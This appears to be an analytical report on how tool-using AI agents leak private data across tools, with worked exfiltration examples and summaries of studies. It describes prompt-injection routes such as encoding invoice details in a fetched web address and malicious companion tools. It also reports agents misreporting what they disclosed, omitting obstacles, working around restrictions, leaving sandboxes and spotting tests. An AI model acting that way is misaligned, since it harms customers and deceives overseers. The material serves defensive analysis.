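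A customer reports an error and links to a discussion of it on a public forum. A stranger has posted hostile text in that discussion. The company has already limited the billing tool to the customer on the ticket, and the agent makes these calls:

| Call | Permission that covers it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the forum page | The agent may open public web pages | Allowed |
| Query the customer's invoices | The agent may read this customer's billing records | Allowed |
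| Fetch another page, with invoice details in its address | The agent may open public web pages | Allowed |

The stranger runs the server that hosts the second page and reads the invoice details in its log. Someone reviewing each tool separately could correctly conclude that the fetch tool has no access to company data and that the billing tool has no connection to the internet. But the agent connected the two by copying text from the billing tool's output into the fetch tool's input.

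Both fetches rely on the same permission, and the second is a leak only because of the billing query between them. In symbols, a system of separate checks permits a session with calls $c_1, \dots, c_n$ when

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} a(c_i) = 1$$

where $a(c)$ is 1 if the call $c$ is allowed and 0 if it is not. The result does not depend on the order of the calls or on what earlier calls returned. Suppose the agent requests a page whose address ends in 4820. That number could be an error code from the ticket or the amount of the customer's last invoice. The call is identical in both cases, so a check that examines only the call must allow both or block both.

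A filter on the fetch tool could still catch some thefts, for example by blocking web addresses that contain anything resembling a card number. It would miss private invoice amounts, discounts and dates, because ordinary addresses also contain such numbers.

### Harmless records that identify a person

Tools can also leak together without an attacker, when an agent combines records that reveal little separately. Suppose a manager asks an agent to write a weekly report for the whole sales team on why customers move to cheaper plans. The CRM tool returns complaints without names, giving only the week, city and text. The billing tool returns the names and cities of customers who changed plans, but no reasons. In one complaint, a customer in Norwich says they are moving to a cheaper plan because they are having cancer treatment.

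The company has 50,000 customers, of whom 1 in 500 moved to a cheaper plan that week and 1 in 100 lives in Norwich. If the two facts are unrelated, the expected number of customers who fit both is

$$50{,}000 \times \frac{1}{500} \times \frac{1}{100} = 1$$

The billing records may therefore contain only one name that fits, and the agent can put that customer's illness in a report for the sales team. A reviewer could reasonably have approved either tool for this task, because the complaint had no name and the billing record had no medical information. Dana's salary was worked out from two totals in one database, which could have logged both. The customer's name and illness, however, come from different systems, and neither system's log shows the combination.

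Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, define this kind of leak formally. If $I$ is the user's harmless request, $O$ is the set of tool outputs $o_1, \dots, o_N$ and $C$ is a sensitive conclusion, they require that

$$(I, \{o_i\}) \nvdash C \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad (I, M) \vdash C \ \text{ for some } M \subseteq O \text{ with } |M| \geq 2$$

where $\vdash$ means "supports with high confidence". No single output is enough to reach the conclusion, but some combination of two or more is. They compare this to older attacks that re-identify people by linking separate datasets, and to the "mosaic effect" in intelligence work, in which an analyst pieces together a secret from unclassified facts.

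In one example, an employee asks an assistant to process a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar contains a matching lunch. The contacts list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about non-compete clauses. The assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in the report to the employee's manager.

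To measure how often models do this, Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 synthetic tasks. In each task, the model chose from six tools, received prepared outputs from the ones it chose, and wrote an answer. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average, but disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Disclosure rates for individual models ranged only from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tools to 93.4% when it depended on five. Four of the models also ran with extended reasoning, which lowered their average leakage from 89.4% to 81.4%.

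These rates do not measure how often such leaks happen in real companies, because Qiao and colleagues designed every task so that the outputs it needed also contained pieces of the secret. They counted any answer that stated or clearly implied the conclusion as a leak. Language models judged the answers, and a manual review of 30% of the tasks agreed with them about 90% of the time. The test does show that a model can do the requested work correctly and still add a conclusion nobody asked for. Removing one of the needed tools would have prevented both the disclosure and the work.

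An outside company can make similar connections if it receives data from several of an agent's tool calls. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes companies that match values from different calls in one session to build a profile of the user. For example, a travel tool might receive a destination, and a pharmacy tool might receive the name of a medicine. If the same company handles both requests, it can learn more than the user meant to share with either service.

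### Credentials copied during ordinary work

An agent can also carry a secret from one tool to another without inferring anything. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted fake credentials in files, databases and web pages, then gave agents routine jobs such as writing a deployment script or exporting an admin page. The agents used eight trustworthy MCP servers and encountered no hostile text. The researchers searched later tool calls for the credentials.

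Some tasks required the agent to copy everything, so copying the credentials was part of following the instruction. The more informative tasks called for a summary, report or script that did not need the credentials. On these tasks, agents still copied credentials from one tool or location to another in 11.5% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 41.3% with MiniMax-M2.7. The other three models fell in between.

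The combination of tools affected leakage more than the choice of model did. GPT-5.4 copied credentials in 29 of 39 runs when it saved material from a web browser to a file or database, but in none of 39 runs of tasks such as writing tests near files that contained secrets. Across all models, the rate for saving from the browser ranged from 66.7% to 92.3%. This is probably because a browser returns the whole page, whereas a database query can leave out the column with the credentials.

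Most of these credentials moved elsewhere inside the test system and did not reach an outsider, so the rates measure the spread of secrets rather than theft. A copied key may still end up in a report that many more people can open. The tasks were artificial, but the rates may understate the spread of sensitive data because the search detected only exact copies of the data or of long fragments of it, and missed anything the agent had paraphrased or encoded.

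### A census of MCP tools

A company can give an agent tools that each perform only one step of a data theft but together make the whole theft possible. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers to find out how common three capabilities are: bringing in text from outside, reading private data and sending data out. These correspond to the support agent's entry points, private sources and exits.

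A language model first read each tool's description and marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky, with three people checking its work. The researchers then ran the tools in Cursor, using dummy private data where they could. This confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total, spread over 370 servers:

| Confirmed capabilities | Tools |
|---|---|
| Bringing in outside text only | 472 |
| Reading private data only | 391 |
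| Sending data out only | 180 |
| Two of the three | 17 |
| All three | 2 |

Of the confirmed tools, 1,043 had only one capability, and two could carry out a whole theft alone. Choosing one tool from each of the three single-capability groups gives $472 \times 391 \times 180$, or about 33 million, possible combinations. Nobody installs all these tools, and many of the combinations would make little sense to an agent. But nobody can test every combination in advance, so a company should examine the tools it has connected.

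Ordinary business software supplied all three capabilities. Social media servers were the most likely to bring in outside text, and development and testing servers were the most likely to read private data. Communication and email servers were the most likely to send data out, and 37% of them could do so. An email tool has to send messages to be of much use, so this high share does not suggest that developers built the tools badly.

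The census probably missed some risky tools. About 30% of the servers required accounts that were hard to obtain, and others depended on complex software or did not run reliably. The sample also covered only public servers that are easy to install, so its percentages may not apply to tools that companies write for themselves.

### Ten tool chains and seven model settings

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could use such tools together. They selected tools largely by popularity and built ten chains, each with one tool for every stage of a theft. Nine chains randomly combined tools from different servers, and the tenth used three tools from one Microsoft 365 server. In each trial, the user made a routine request that led the agent to read hostile text. The theft counted as successful if the private data reached the intended recipient.

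Nine of the ten tool chains leaked data at least once in ten trials each, and 36 of the 100 trials ended in a leak. The chain that leaked most often, in eight of its ten trials, fetched a web page, read a local file and sent the file's contents through Gmail. The only chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a tool for naming folders in a record collection. The researchers suggest that the agent had no natural reason to use those three together. Related tools leaked more readily, which is a problem for companies because they usually choose tools that work well together.

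In a second experiment, they ran the web page, file and Gmail chain with different models. They used five client applications and three wordings of the hostile text, with five attempts for each combination. Cursor's automatic model selection was available only in Cursor, and DeepSeek-R1 was tested only in the other four clients. Adding up the results for each model gives the following totals:

| Model | Successful thefts | Attempts | Rate |
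|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 | 16% |
| Cursor's automatic selection | 9 | 15 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 60 | 75% |

The tools and their permissions were the same throughout, so the model made a large difference. A company using GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet would have blocked all of these attempts without changing any tool. However, the attackers used only three wordings and did not adapt them to the models that resisted. Even if every attempt had been independent, 75 failed attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

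The client could matter too. Nine of the 12 thefts from GPT-4.1 happened in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and none happened in two of the other clients, so a model's result in one client may not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

All these trials ran with automatic execution, so nobody could stop a suspicious call. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation steps could lower the success rate in practice. They also cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced ones let the agent act without approval. The named models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe the models that companies can buy in late 2026. The census depends less on the model because it counts what the tools can do.

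### Tools that collect other tools' data

Zhao and colleagues tested chains in which every tool was legitimate and the attacker controlled only the text that the agent read. An attacker may also persuade a company to install a malicious tool. That tool does not need its own access to private data if the agent passes it the output of other tools.

*Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, studies this threat. An agent chooses tools largely by their descriptions, so an attacker can describe a malicious tool as a useful step before or after a popular one. The agent then calls both and may pass private data to the malicious tool as an ordinary input. Developers can add such a tool by accident, because LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building agents, let them import tools in bundles.

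The researchers built a program that created a malicious companion for each of 66 real tools from those frameworks. For 50 of the 66, an agent used the companion, and for 48 the companion also obtained data, including document contents, medical searches and home addresses. A tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds, so the totals do not mean that the attack usually succeeded. The test agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

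Since one tool in each of these attacks was malicious, careful vetting would help more here than against hostile text. But a review of the legitimate tool would find nothing wrong, because that tool returned the right data to the agent that requested it. A review of the malicious tool might also miss the problem, since the tool can work as described and later load a different description from its maker's server.

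Croce and South (2025), in *Trivial Trojans*, demonstrated such a leak on a small scale with a real bank account. They added fewer than 25 lines of code to an official example of a weather server and connected it to Claude's desktop application alongside a banking server. The two servers had no connection to each other, but the agent looked up the account balance and passed it to the weather server, which sent it to an outside address. The application asked for approval before each call, and one of the researchers, acting as the user, accepted every request. The demonstration therefore does not show how many real users would do the same.

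A route, as counted here, consists of an entry point, a private source and an exit, so the number of routes can grow at most with the cube of the number of tools. Croce and South overstate this growth when they write that each new server expands the attack surface "exponentially". Even with cubic growth, however, routes soon far outnumber reviews at a company that reviews tools one by one.

### Whether tools make a model leak more

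Adding a tool might also make the model itself worse at keeping a secret. Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Whispers in the Machine*. The current version covers ten agents built on open models, with 20 arrangements of email, notes, calendar and cloud-storage tools.

The researchers first put a secret number in a model's instructions, told the model to keep it confidential and tried 14 types of attack. They then gave the model one tool, put the secret in that tool and adapted the attacks to retrieve it. The average leakage rates for two sizes of Llama 3.1 were:

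| Model | Secret in the instructions, no tool | Secret in one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.4% | 63.0% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that tools amplify leakage. Their comparison only partly supports this, because besides adding a tool, they changed the location of the secret and the wording of the attack. A model may be less likely to reveal a number in its own instructions than one it reads in a calendar entry. The test also used a single tool, so it does not show that combining tools increases the risk.

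Another of their experiments is closer to a cross-tool leak. An agent had access to Gmail and Google Drive, and a user asked it to summarise an email that an attacker had written. In 198 of 200 attempts, the agent fetched a password from a file in Drive and emailed it to the attacker. The leak required both tools, because the agent needed Drive to open the file and Gmail to send the password.

The models in these experiments date from 2024. The larger Llama model leaked more than the smaller one, and Evertz and colleagues suggest that better language understanding also makes a model better at following a sophisticated attack. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not fit that pattern in later tests by Zhao and colleagues, so more capable models do not always leak more.

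### The least-privilege objection

A supporter of least privilege can argue that these are simply cases of tools with too much access. Zhao and colleagues partly agree, naming missing least privilege as one of two root causes. The other is that nothing separates outside text from the agent's decisions about which tool to call. In their main example, a user asks for recent social media posts, but the agent can also read a local file containing access keys and send email. With only the tool for searching posts, the agent could not have stolen the keys.

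The support agent should not have an unrestricted web-fetch tool either, if staff can open the few links that matter. Removing it eliminates 15 routes. A company should therefore restrict individual tools before it tries anything more complicated, because doing so would stop many of the attacks in these studies.

Restricting access is less effective when the task needs the whole route from source to destination. To explain an invoice, the support agent has to read the customer's message, look up the billing record and send a reply. Li, Sun and colleagues make the same point about their migration and reporting tasks, where the agent needs permission to read the source and write to the destination. Narrower scopes can keep some credentials out of the source, but they cannot stop the agent from copying a credential into a report if it needs the file that contains it. Similarly, the assistant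 that prepared the expense report needed the outputs that revealed the employee's plans.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as least privilege. A fixed scope stays the same throughout a session, whatever the agent has read. A company could instead make each permission depend on the session so far, so that the check on call $c_i$ becomes

$$a(c_i \mid h_{i-1})$$

where $h_{i-1}$ is the history of earlier calls and their results. In the forum example, a rule could block web fetches once the agent has read billing data. The agent could still open the forum page, look up the invoices and answer the customer, but it could not make the second fetch. A fixed scope could achieve this only by distinguishing between the two addresses, for example with a list of approved sites. Such a list can still fail, as Superhuman's did.

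One could reasonably call the rule least privilege applied moment by moment, since the 1975 principle does not require a program's permissions to stay the same. But the fetch tool's rule depends on what the billing tool returns, so the company could no longer write it by looking at the fetch tool alone. The objection is therefore correct about the principle but no longer supports reviewing each tool separately.

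Lahjouji and Colaco draw a similar distinction between access control, which decides who may see data at its source, and information-flow control, which follows the data as it moves. In their survey, only information-flow control addresses both inferences drawn across several sessions and leaks that arise from combining data. This is a judgement about what each method is designed to cover, not how well any product works.

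Rules that depend on what the agent has already done also block some harmless work. If the agent reads the invoices and then finds that it needs the forum page, the rule stops it from opening the page. The company could have the agent fetch all linked pages before it opens billing records, or pass such tickets to staff. For the sales report, a similar rule could withhold customers' names once the agent has read the complaints. The agent could still count how many people changed plans and list their reasons, but it could not look up a customer the manager wanted to call.

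## The case for relying on the model and on human approval

A model with good judgement could read a customer's invoices and then open a web page without leaking the invoices, so it would need no rule against doing both. Current models resist injected text far better than the models targeted in most of the attacks described so far. They can also read a request, a company policy and a customer's file together and judge what a particular recipient should see, which a fixed permission cannot do. For the riskiest calls, the application can ask a person for approval first.

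The toolchain tests by Zhao and colleagues give some support to relying on the model. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt to make them leak data, while other models leaked data with the same tools.

### How often injected text still works

A figure for injection resistance means little without the attack budget, the number of attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, launched a public tracker of the risks of AI models on 1 December. It also tests models privately for AI laboratories, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

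According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models did almost as well. The most vulnerable model was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3%. Its weights are public, and models with public weights generally did worse, which matters to companies that host their own model to keep customer data in-house.

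Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's own results on a Gray Swan benchmark for Claude Opus 5 and several rivals. Two articles in The Decoder also draw on developers' reports. *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* adds results for Claude Fable 5, and *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from November 2025.

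| Model | Attempts allowed | Attackers who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 15 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% |

Gray Swan may have changed its attacks between these tests, so the table shows the trend only roughly, but the improvement is large. In late 2025, ten attempts defeated one of the most resistant models a third of the time. By mid-2026, 15 attempts defeated its successor in one case out of 50.

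Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since replaced the models in the Claude and GPT rows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 20% probably overstates the risk from OpenAI's current models. The risk also depends on how the hostile text arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed instructions into the chat, but failed more often when the text came through tools, as it would for the support agent.

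Google's results show that a low attack success rate can be misleading. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports Google's statement that no attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Carbon and 0.7% succeeded against Argon. About a month later, Gray Swan's own tracker showed rates above 2% for both. Either a smaller attack budget in Google's test or newer attacks in Gray Swan's would explain the difference.

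### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can also overstate how well a defence works, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made this argument in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). They tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Google had warned that summer that attacks which evolve against a particular defence make basic protections ineffective, according to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Multi-Layered Defenses to Secure GenAI from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025).

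Developers have since published results for larger numbers of attack attempts, including Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which covered up to 200 attempts in different settings. VentureBeat reports that none of the 200 succeeded when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The model's security therefore depended heavily on the tools it had, and a company cannot assume that a result for coding applies to an agent that reads customers' complaints.

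Later models also did better under sustained attack. In its summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, the agency Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on the model as a coding agent, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a web-browsing agent in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios.

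Persistence helps attackers less than simple probability would suggest. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For Opus 4.5, with $p$ at 4.7%, this gives 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. For Opus 5, it gives 3.0% after 15 attempts, against a measured 2.0%. The attacks in the set apparently all fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. An attacker who finds a weak scenario can keep using it, so a company should find out which of its agent's tasks are vulnerable, as well as how many.

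SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and almost 7,000 prompts spread over 1,456 conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single prompt and 24.7% over a conversation. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 3.6% and 16.2%. In the conversations, the attackers rephrased refused requests, took on personas and escalated gradually, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Three Amazon models did better in conversations than with single prompts, so a single-prompt score does not predict whether a model will do better or worse over a conversation.

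These attackers prompted the model directly instead of hiding text in data, so the rates are weak evidence about attacks through planted leads or emails. The rates are still relevant to the support agent because any customer can keep replying to it.

### Judging whether a disclosure is appropriate

To prevent leaks that involve no attacker, the model has to know what is appropriate to share. Contextual integrity, the theory of privacy that Lahjouji and Colaco apply to such judgements, holds that a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of its setting. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, describe a flow by five features:

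- the person the data is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of data;
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the data moves.

Changing any one of these features can turn a proper disclosure into a leak. When the support agent tells a customer that their introductory discount has ended, the customer is both the subject and the recipient. If the recipient were a competitor, the same sentence would be a leak. The transmission principle is the hardest feature to write into a permission. In the renewal-risk tasks described earlier, the customer, the score and the company were the same, and only the staff messages about sharing the score differed. The best argument for relying on the model's judgement is that it can read those messages and a database role cannot.

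Fu and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, tested that judgement in simulated office work. Each of their 125 scenarios has a sender, a recipient and a task, such as briefing a superior or writing to an outside partner. The agent searches email, chat, calendars and meeting records, and normally encounters four facts that the recipient needs and four that the recipient should not receive. If $D$ is the set of facts the agent discloses, the two main measures are

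$$\text{leakage} = \frac{|D \cap E_{sens}|}{|E_{sens}|}, \qquad \text{conveyance} = \frac{|D \cap E_{ess}|}{|E_{ess}|}$$

where $E_{sens}$ contains the sensitive facts and $E_{ess}$ the essential ones. A scenario counts as a violation if the agent discloses even one sensitive fact. Results for six of the nine models were:

| Model | Scenarios with a violation | Sensitive facts disclosed | Essential facts conveyed |
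|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 42.6% | 22.0% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 looks safest mainly because it left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Models that conveyed more of the needed information also tended to leak more, which Fu and colleagues describe as a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. The correlation was moderate, at about 0.4, and the table contains exceptions. GPT-4.1 conveyed more than Qwen-2.5 and leaked about half as much, so better judgement can improve both privacy and usefulness.

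The agents were generally more careful with outsiders than with colleagues, and they leaked more to superiors than to subordinates. GPT-5 committed a violation in 36% of scenarios where it reported to superiors, 24% where it wrote to subordinates and 17% where the recipient was external. The models seem to have learned to share less with outsiders, but they were less reliable at selecting which facts a particular person should have. In a negotiation, for example, a model might reveal its own side's walk-away price.

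Fu and colleagues found that using a larger model or more reasoning did not reliably solve the problem, but the models they tested are all at least a year old. GPT-5.2 also generated the scenarios and judged the answers, and its judgements agreed with people's 83–91% of the time.

### Twelve routine tasks

More recent evidence comes from the government AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three unnamed models 12 workplace tasks with no planted hostile text. The tasks included processing a refund, publishing help articles based on support records, and sending outside partners a summary of a meeting whose notes also discussed suing those partners. Each institute wrote six tasks, and both ran all 12 in their own test environments, ten times per model.

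Another language model graded each run against 5 to 15 specific questions, such as whether an email contained an access key. A run was fully correct if the agent did everything the task required and fully safe if it passed every question about data handling. In Singapore's environment, the results were:

| Tasks written by | Model | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 38.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% |
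| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 100% | 58.3% |
| Singapore | C | 50.0% | 55.0% | 23.3% |
| South Korea | A | 71.4% | 46.4% | 21.4% |
| South Korea | B | 74.5% | 60.0% | 36.4% |
| South Korea | C | 65.4% | 36.5% | 19.2% |

Model B's results support relying on the model for some tasks but not others. It made no data-handling mistakes in 60 runs of Singapore's tasks, and only one of its runs of the same tasks in the Korean environment fell short. But at least four in ten of its runs contained a mistake on South Korea's tasks, which involved moving internal material into public or partner channels. A company that had tested Model B only on Singapore's tasks would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been wrong to trust it with South Korea's.

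Models that completed a task correctly did not always protect data. In one task, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop order asked who the supplier was and what it charged. In Singapore's environment, Models A and C completed every part of that task correctly in every run, but also broke at least one rule on protected data each time. Model B withheld the information in every run.

A refund case shows that an agent can state a rule and then break it. The customer's file contained an internal risk rating of "critical" and a watchlist flag. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it should escalate the request and must not share those flags with the customer. Its reply to the customer began appropriately but then included an internal summary that listed the rating, the flag and the concerns about earlier refunds. In its final report, the agent stated that it had not revealed the flags. Baek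 and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge a run by what the agent sent, not by what it said it understood.

In the onboarding task, some agents guessed a new employee's email address instead of looking it up. At least eight of the guesses for one employee had the wrong domain, so in a real company the handover details could have gone to whoever owned that domain. A narrow tool prevents this mistake completely. For example, the support agent's reply tool can write only to the customer on the ticket, so a wrong guess would do no harm.

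The evaluation has weaknesses, since the institutes got noticeably different scores from the same tasks and models, and people reviewed only a tenth of the runs. But such failures also happen in real work. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review. It exposed live passwords and personnel-system tokens after reading entire configuration files across ten sessions.

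### Customers who push

The laptop customer's persistence was part of the test. *DUMA-Bench* measured the effect of an active user by running 14 models on 35 tasks, first with no user taking part and then with a simulated user who replied to the agent. Four of the tasks involve CRM records that mix shareable and protected fields. Besides the task with the request for a "full package", one has a user describe a protected field as harmless, and another has a user claim a supervisor's approval, cite data-protection law or threaten legal action.

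On the four CRM tasks, the share of runs that broke the security rules rose from 5.6% without a user to 24.9% with one. Across all 35 tasks, it rose from 26.9% to 41.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 5.0% to 8.6%, while GPT-5's rose from 25.7% to 64.7%. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Sonnet with an active user, at 16.4%, so buying the most capable model does not guarantee the best protection.

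The comparison does not isolate the effect of pressure, because adding a user also makes the exchange longer and lets the state of the system change during it. Four tasks are also a small sample. Still, a support agent always has an active user, so the higher figure is more relevant.

Models have improved since Salesforce published CRMArena-Pro in 2025. That paper found that agents had almost no awareness of confidentiality by default, and that telling them to protect data often made them worse at their work. Model B's results show that a model can now do much better, though not on every task.

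### Limits that exist only in the instructions

A company can write rules into the agent's instructions, such as a ban on opening other customers' files, but they work only as long as the model follows them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the impact as minimal, but it responded with a technical limit rather than a better instruction, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

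Anthropic's newer models cross access boundaries less often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and a model could complete most tasks only by leaving it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

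The progress is real, but the test may exaggerate it. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The same concern applies to Google's model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi calls its resistance to injection "world class" but notes that it recognises tests much more often than its predecessors. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its measured leak rate will be lower than its leak rate in real use.

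### What a person sees before approving

Human approval is meant to catch the model's mistakes. Google introduced a confirmation step for risky actions in 2025, and its *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a component that reviews each proposed action and asks the user before any high-impact one. OpenAI similarly advises developers to have the model keep working on reversible steps but check with the user before irreversible or destructive ones, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*.

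The division between reversible and irreversible actions suits deletions and payments better than leaks. If an agent looks up an invoice and then opens a web page whose address contains the invoice details, the page request is irreversible, because nobody can retrieve data from a stranger's server. Yet the agent could reasonably treat both steps as reversible, since looking up an invoice changes nothing and opening a web page seems just as harmless.

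Approval works best when the reviewer can see both the data and the recipient. If the agent that emailed a payment record to an auditor had first shown the user its draft, the user could have noticed the card number. A support supervisor who reads a reply before it is sent can remove an internal risk rating from it.

Human approval works less well for the forum example. An approval prompt typically shows a tool's name and the values the agent wants to pass to it. All three requests look plausible for a ticket about an error. To recognise the last one as a leak, the reviewer would need to know that the number in the web address came from the billing query, which the prompt does not show. The reviewer could compare the address with every earlier result, but the agent may have encoded the number or split it between two requests.

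Some leaks never trigger an approval request. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser loaded an image in the agent's answer, so there was no tool call to refuse. In BodySnatcher, the agent did ask for confirmation, but it asked the attacker, who was impersonating an employee.

Reviewers may also be misled if they rely on the agent's own account of its work. In the refund case, a supervisor who read only the agent's final report would have believed that the customer never saw the flags. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers should therefore see the actual message and recipient from the tool call instead of the model's summary.

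### Approval fatigue

People who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them, as Supabase warned its customers. Zhao and colleagues cite usage figures consistent with this, in which experienced users let agents act without approval about twice as often as new users. This evidence is indirect, since experienced users might have stopped checking because they were tired of it or because they had learned which tasks were safe. The comparison of permission methods among 113 people gives more support to approval, since deciding case by case blocked more overreach than policies written in advance. But the experiment was too short to show how carefully the same people would read requests after seeing a thousand of them.

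The workload alone makes it impractical for a person to approve everything a busy agent does. If the support agent writes 2,000 replies a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take almost 17 hours of staff time. A company would have to choose which replies to review. If the model makes that choice, text that manipulates the model can also cause it to skip the review. A fixed rule is safer, such as sending a person every reply that contains a link or mentions another customer.

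The company can also test its reviewers by occasionally inserting fake replies that contain invented confidential data and recording how many they stop. Without this test, the company does not know how much protection the approval step adds.

### A tolerable failure rate

Whether a failure rate is low enough depends on how often the agent faces the risk. If $N$ is the number of risky cases a year, $p$ is the chance that the model fails in one of them and $c$ is the share of failures that reviewers catch, the expected number of leaks is

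$$L = N \, p \, (1-c)$$

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the support agent's 2,000 daily tickets contains hostile text, which is 730 attacks a year. To keep leaks to one a year without reviewers, the company needs a $p$ of at most $1/730$, or 0.14%. Claude Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% would produce about one and a half leaks a year. If reviewers caught 90% of the failures, the same model would leak about once in seven years. But attacks that succeed against the model may also look harmless to a reviewer, so 90% is optimistic for data hidden in an address.

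Leaks without an attacker are a harder problem because every reply is a risky case, and $N$ rises to 730,000. Even if the company accepted one improper disclosure a week, the failure rate after review would have to stay below about one in 14,000. The published tests are far too small to show that a model meets this limit. Model B's 60 safe runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, and a company would need around 42,000 runs with no failures to show a rate below one in 14,000. Most real tickets are easier than the test tasks, so the agent's actual failure rate is probably much lower than the benchmark rates, but the company would have to measure it on its own tickets.

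The number of leaks a company can tolerate also depends on the size of each one. With row limits on the billing tool, a successful attack exposes one customer's invoices, and one such leak a year might be acceptable. If the agent can read all 50,000 customers' records, a single failure could expose them all, and a rate of 0.2% is too high.

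## The case for controlling how data moves between tools

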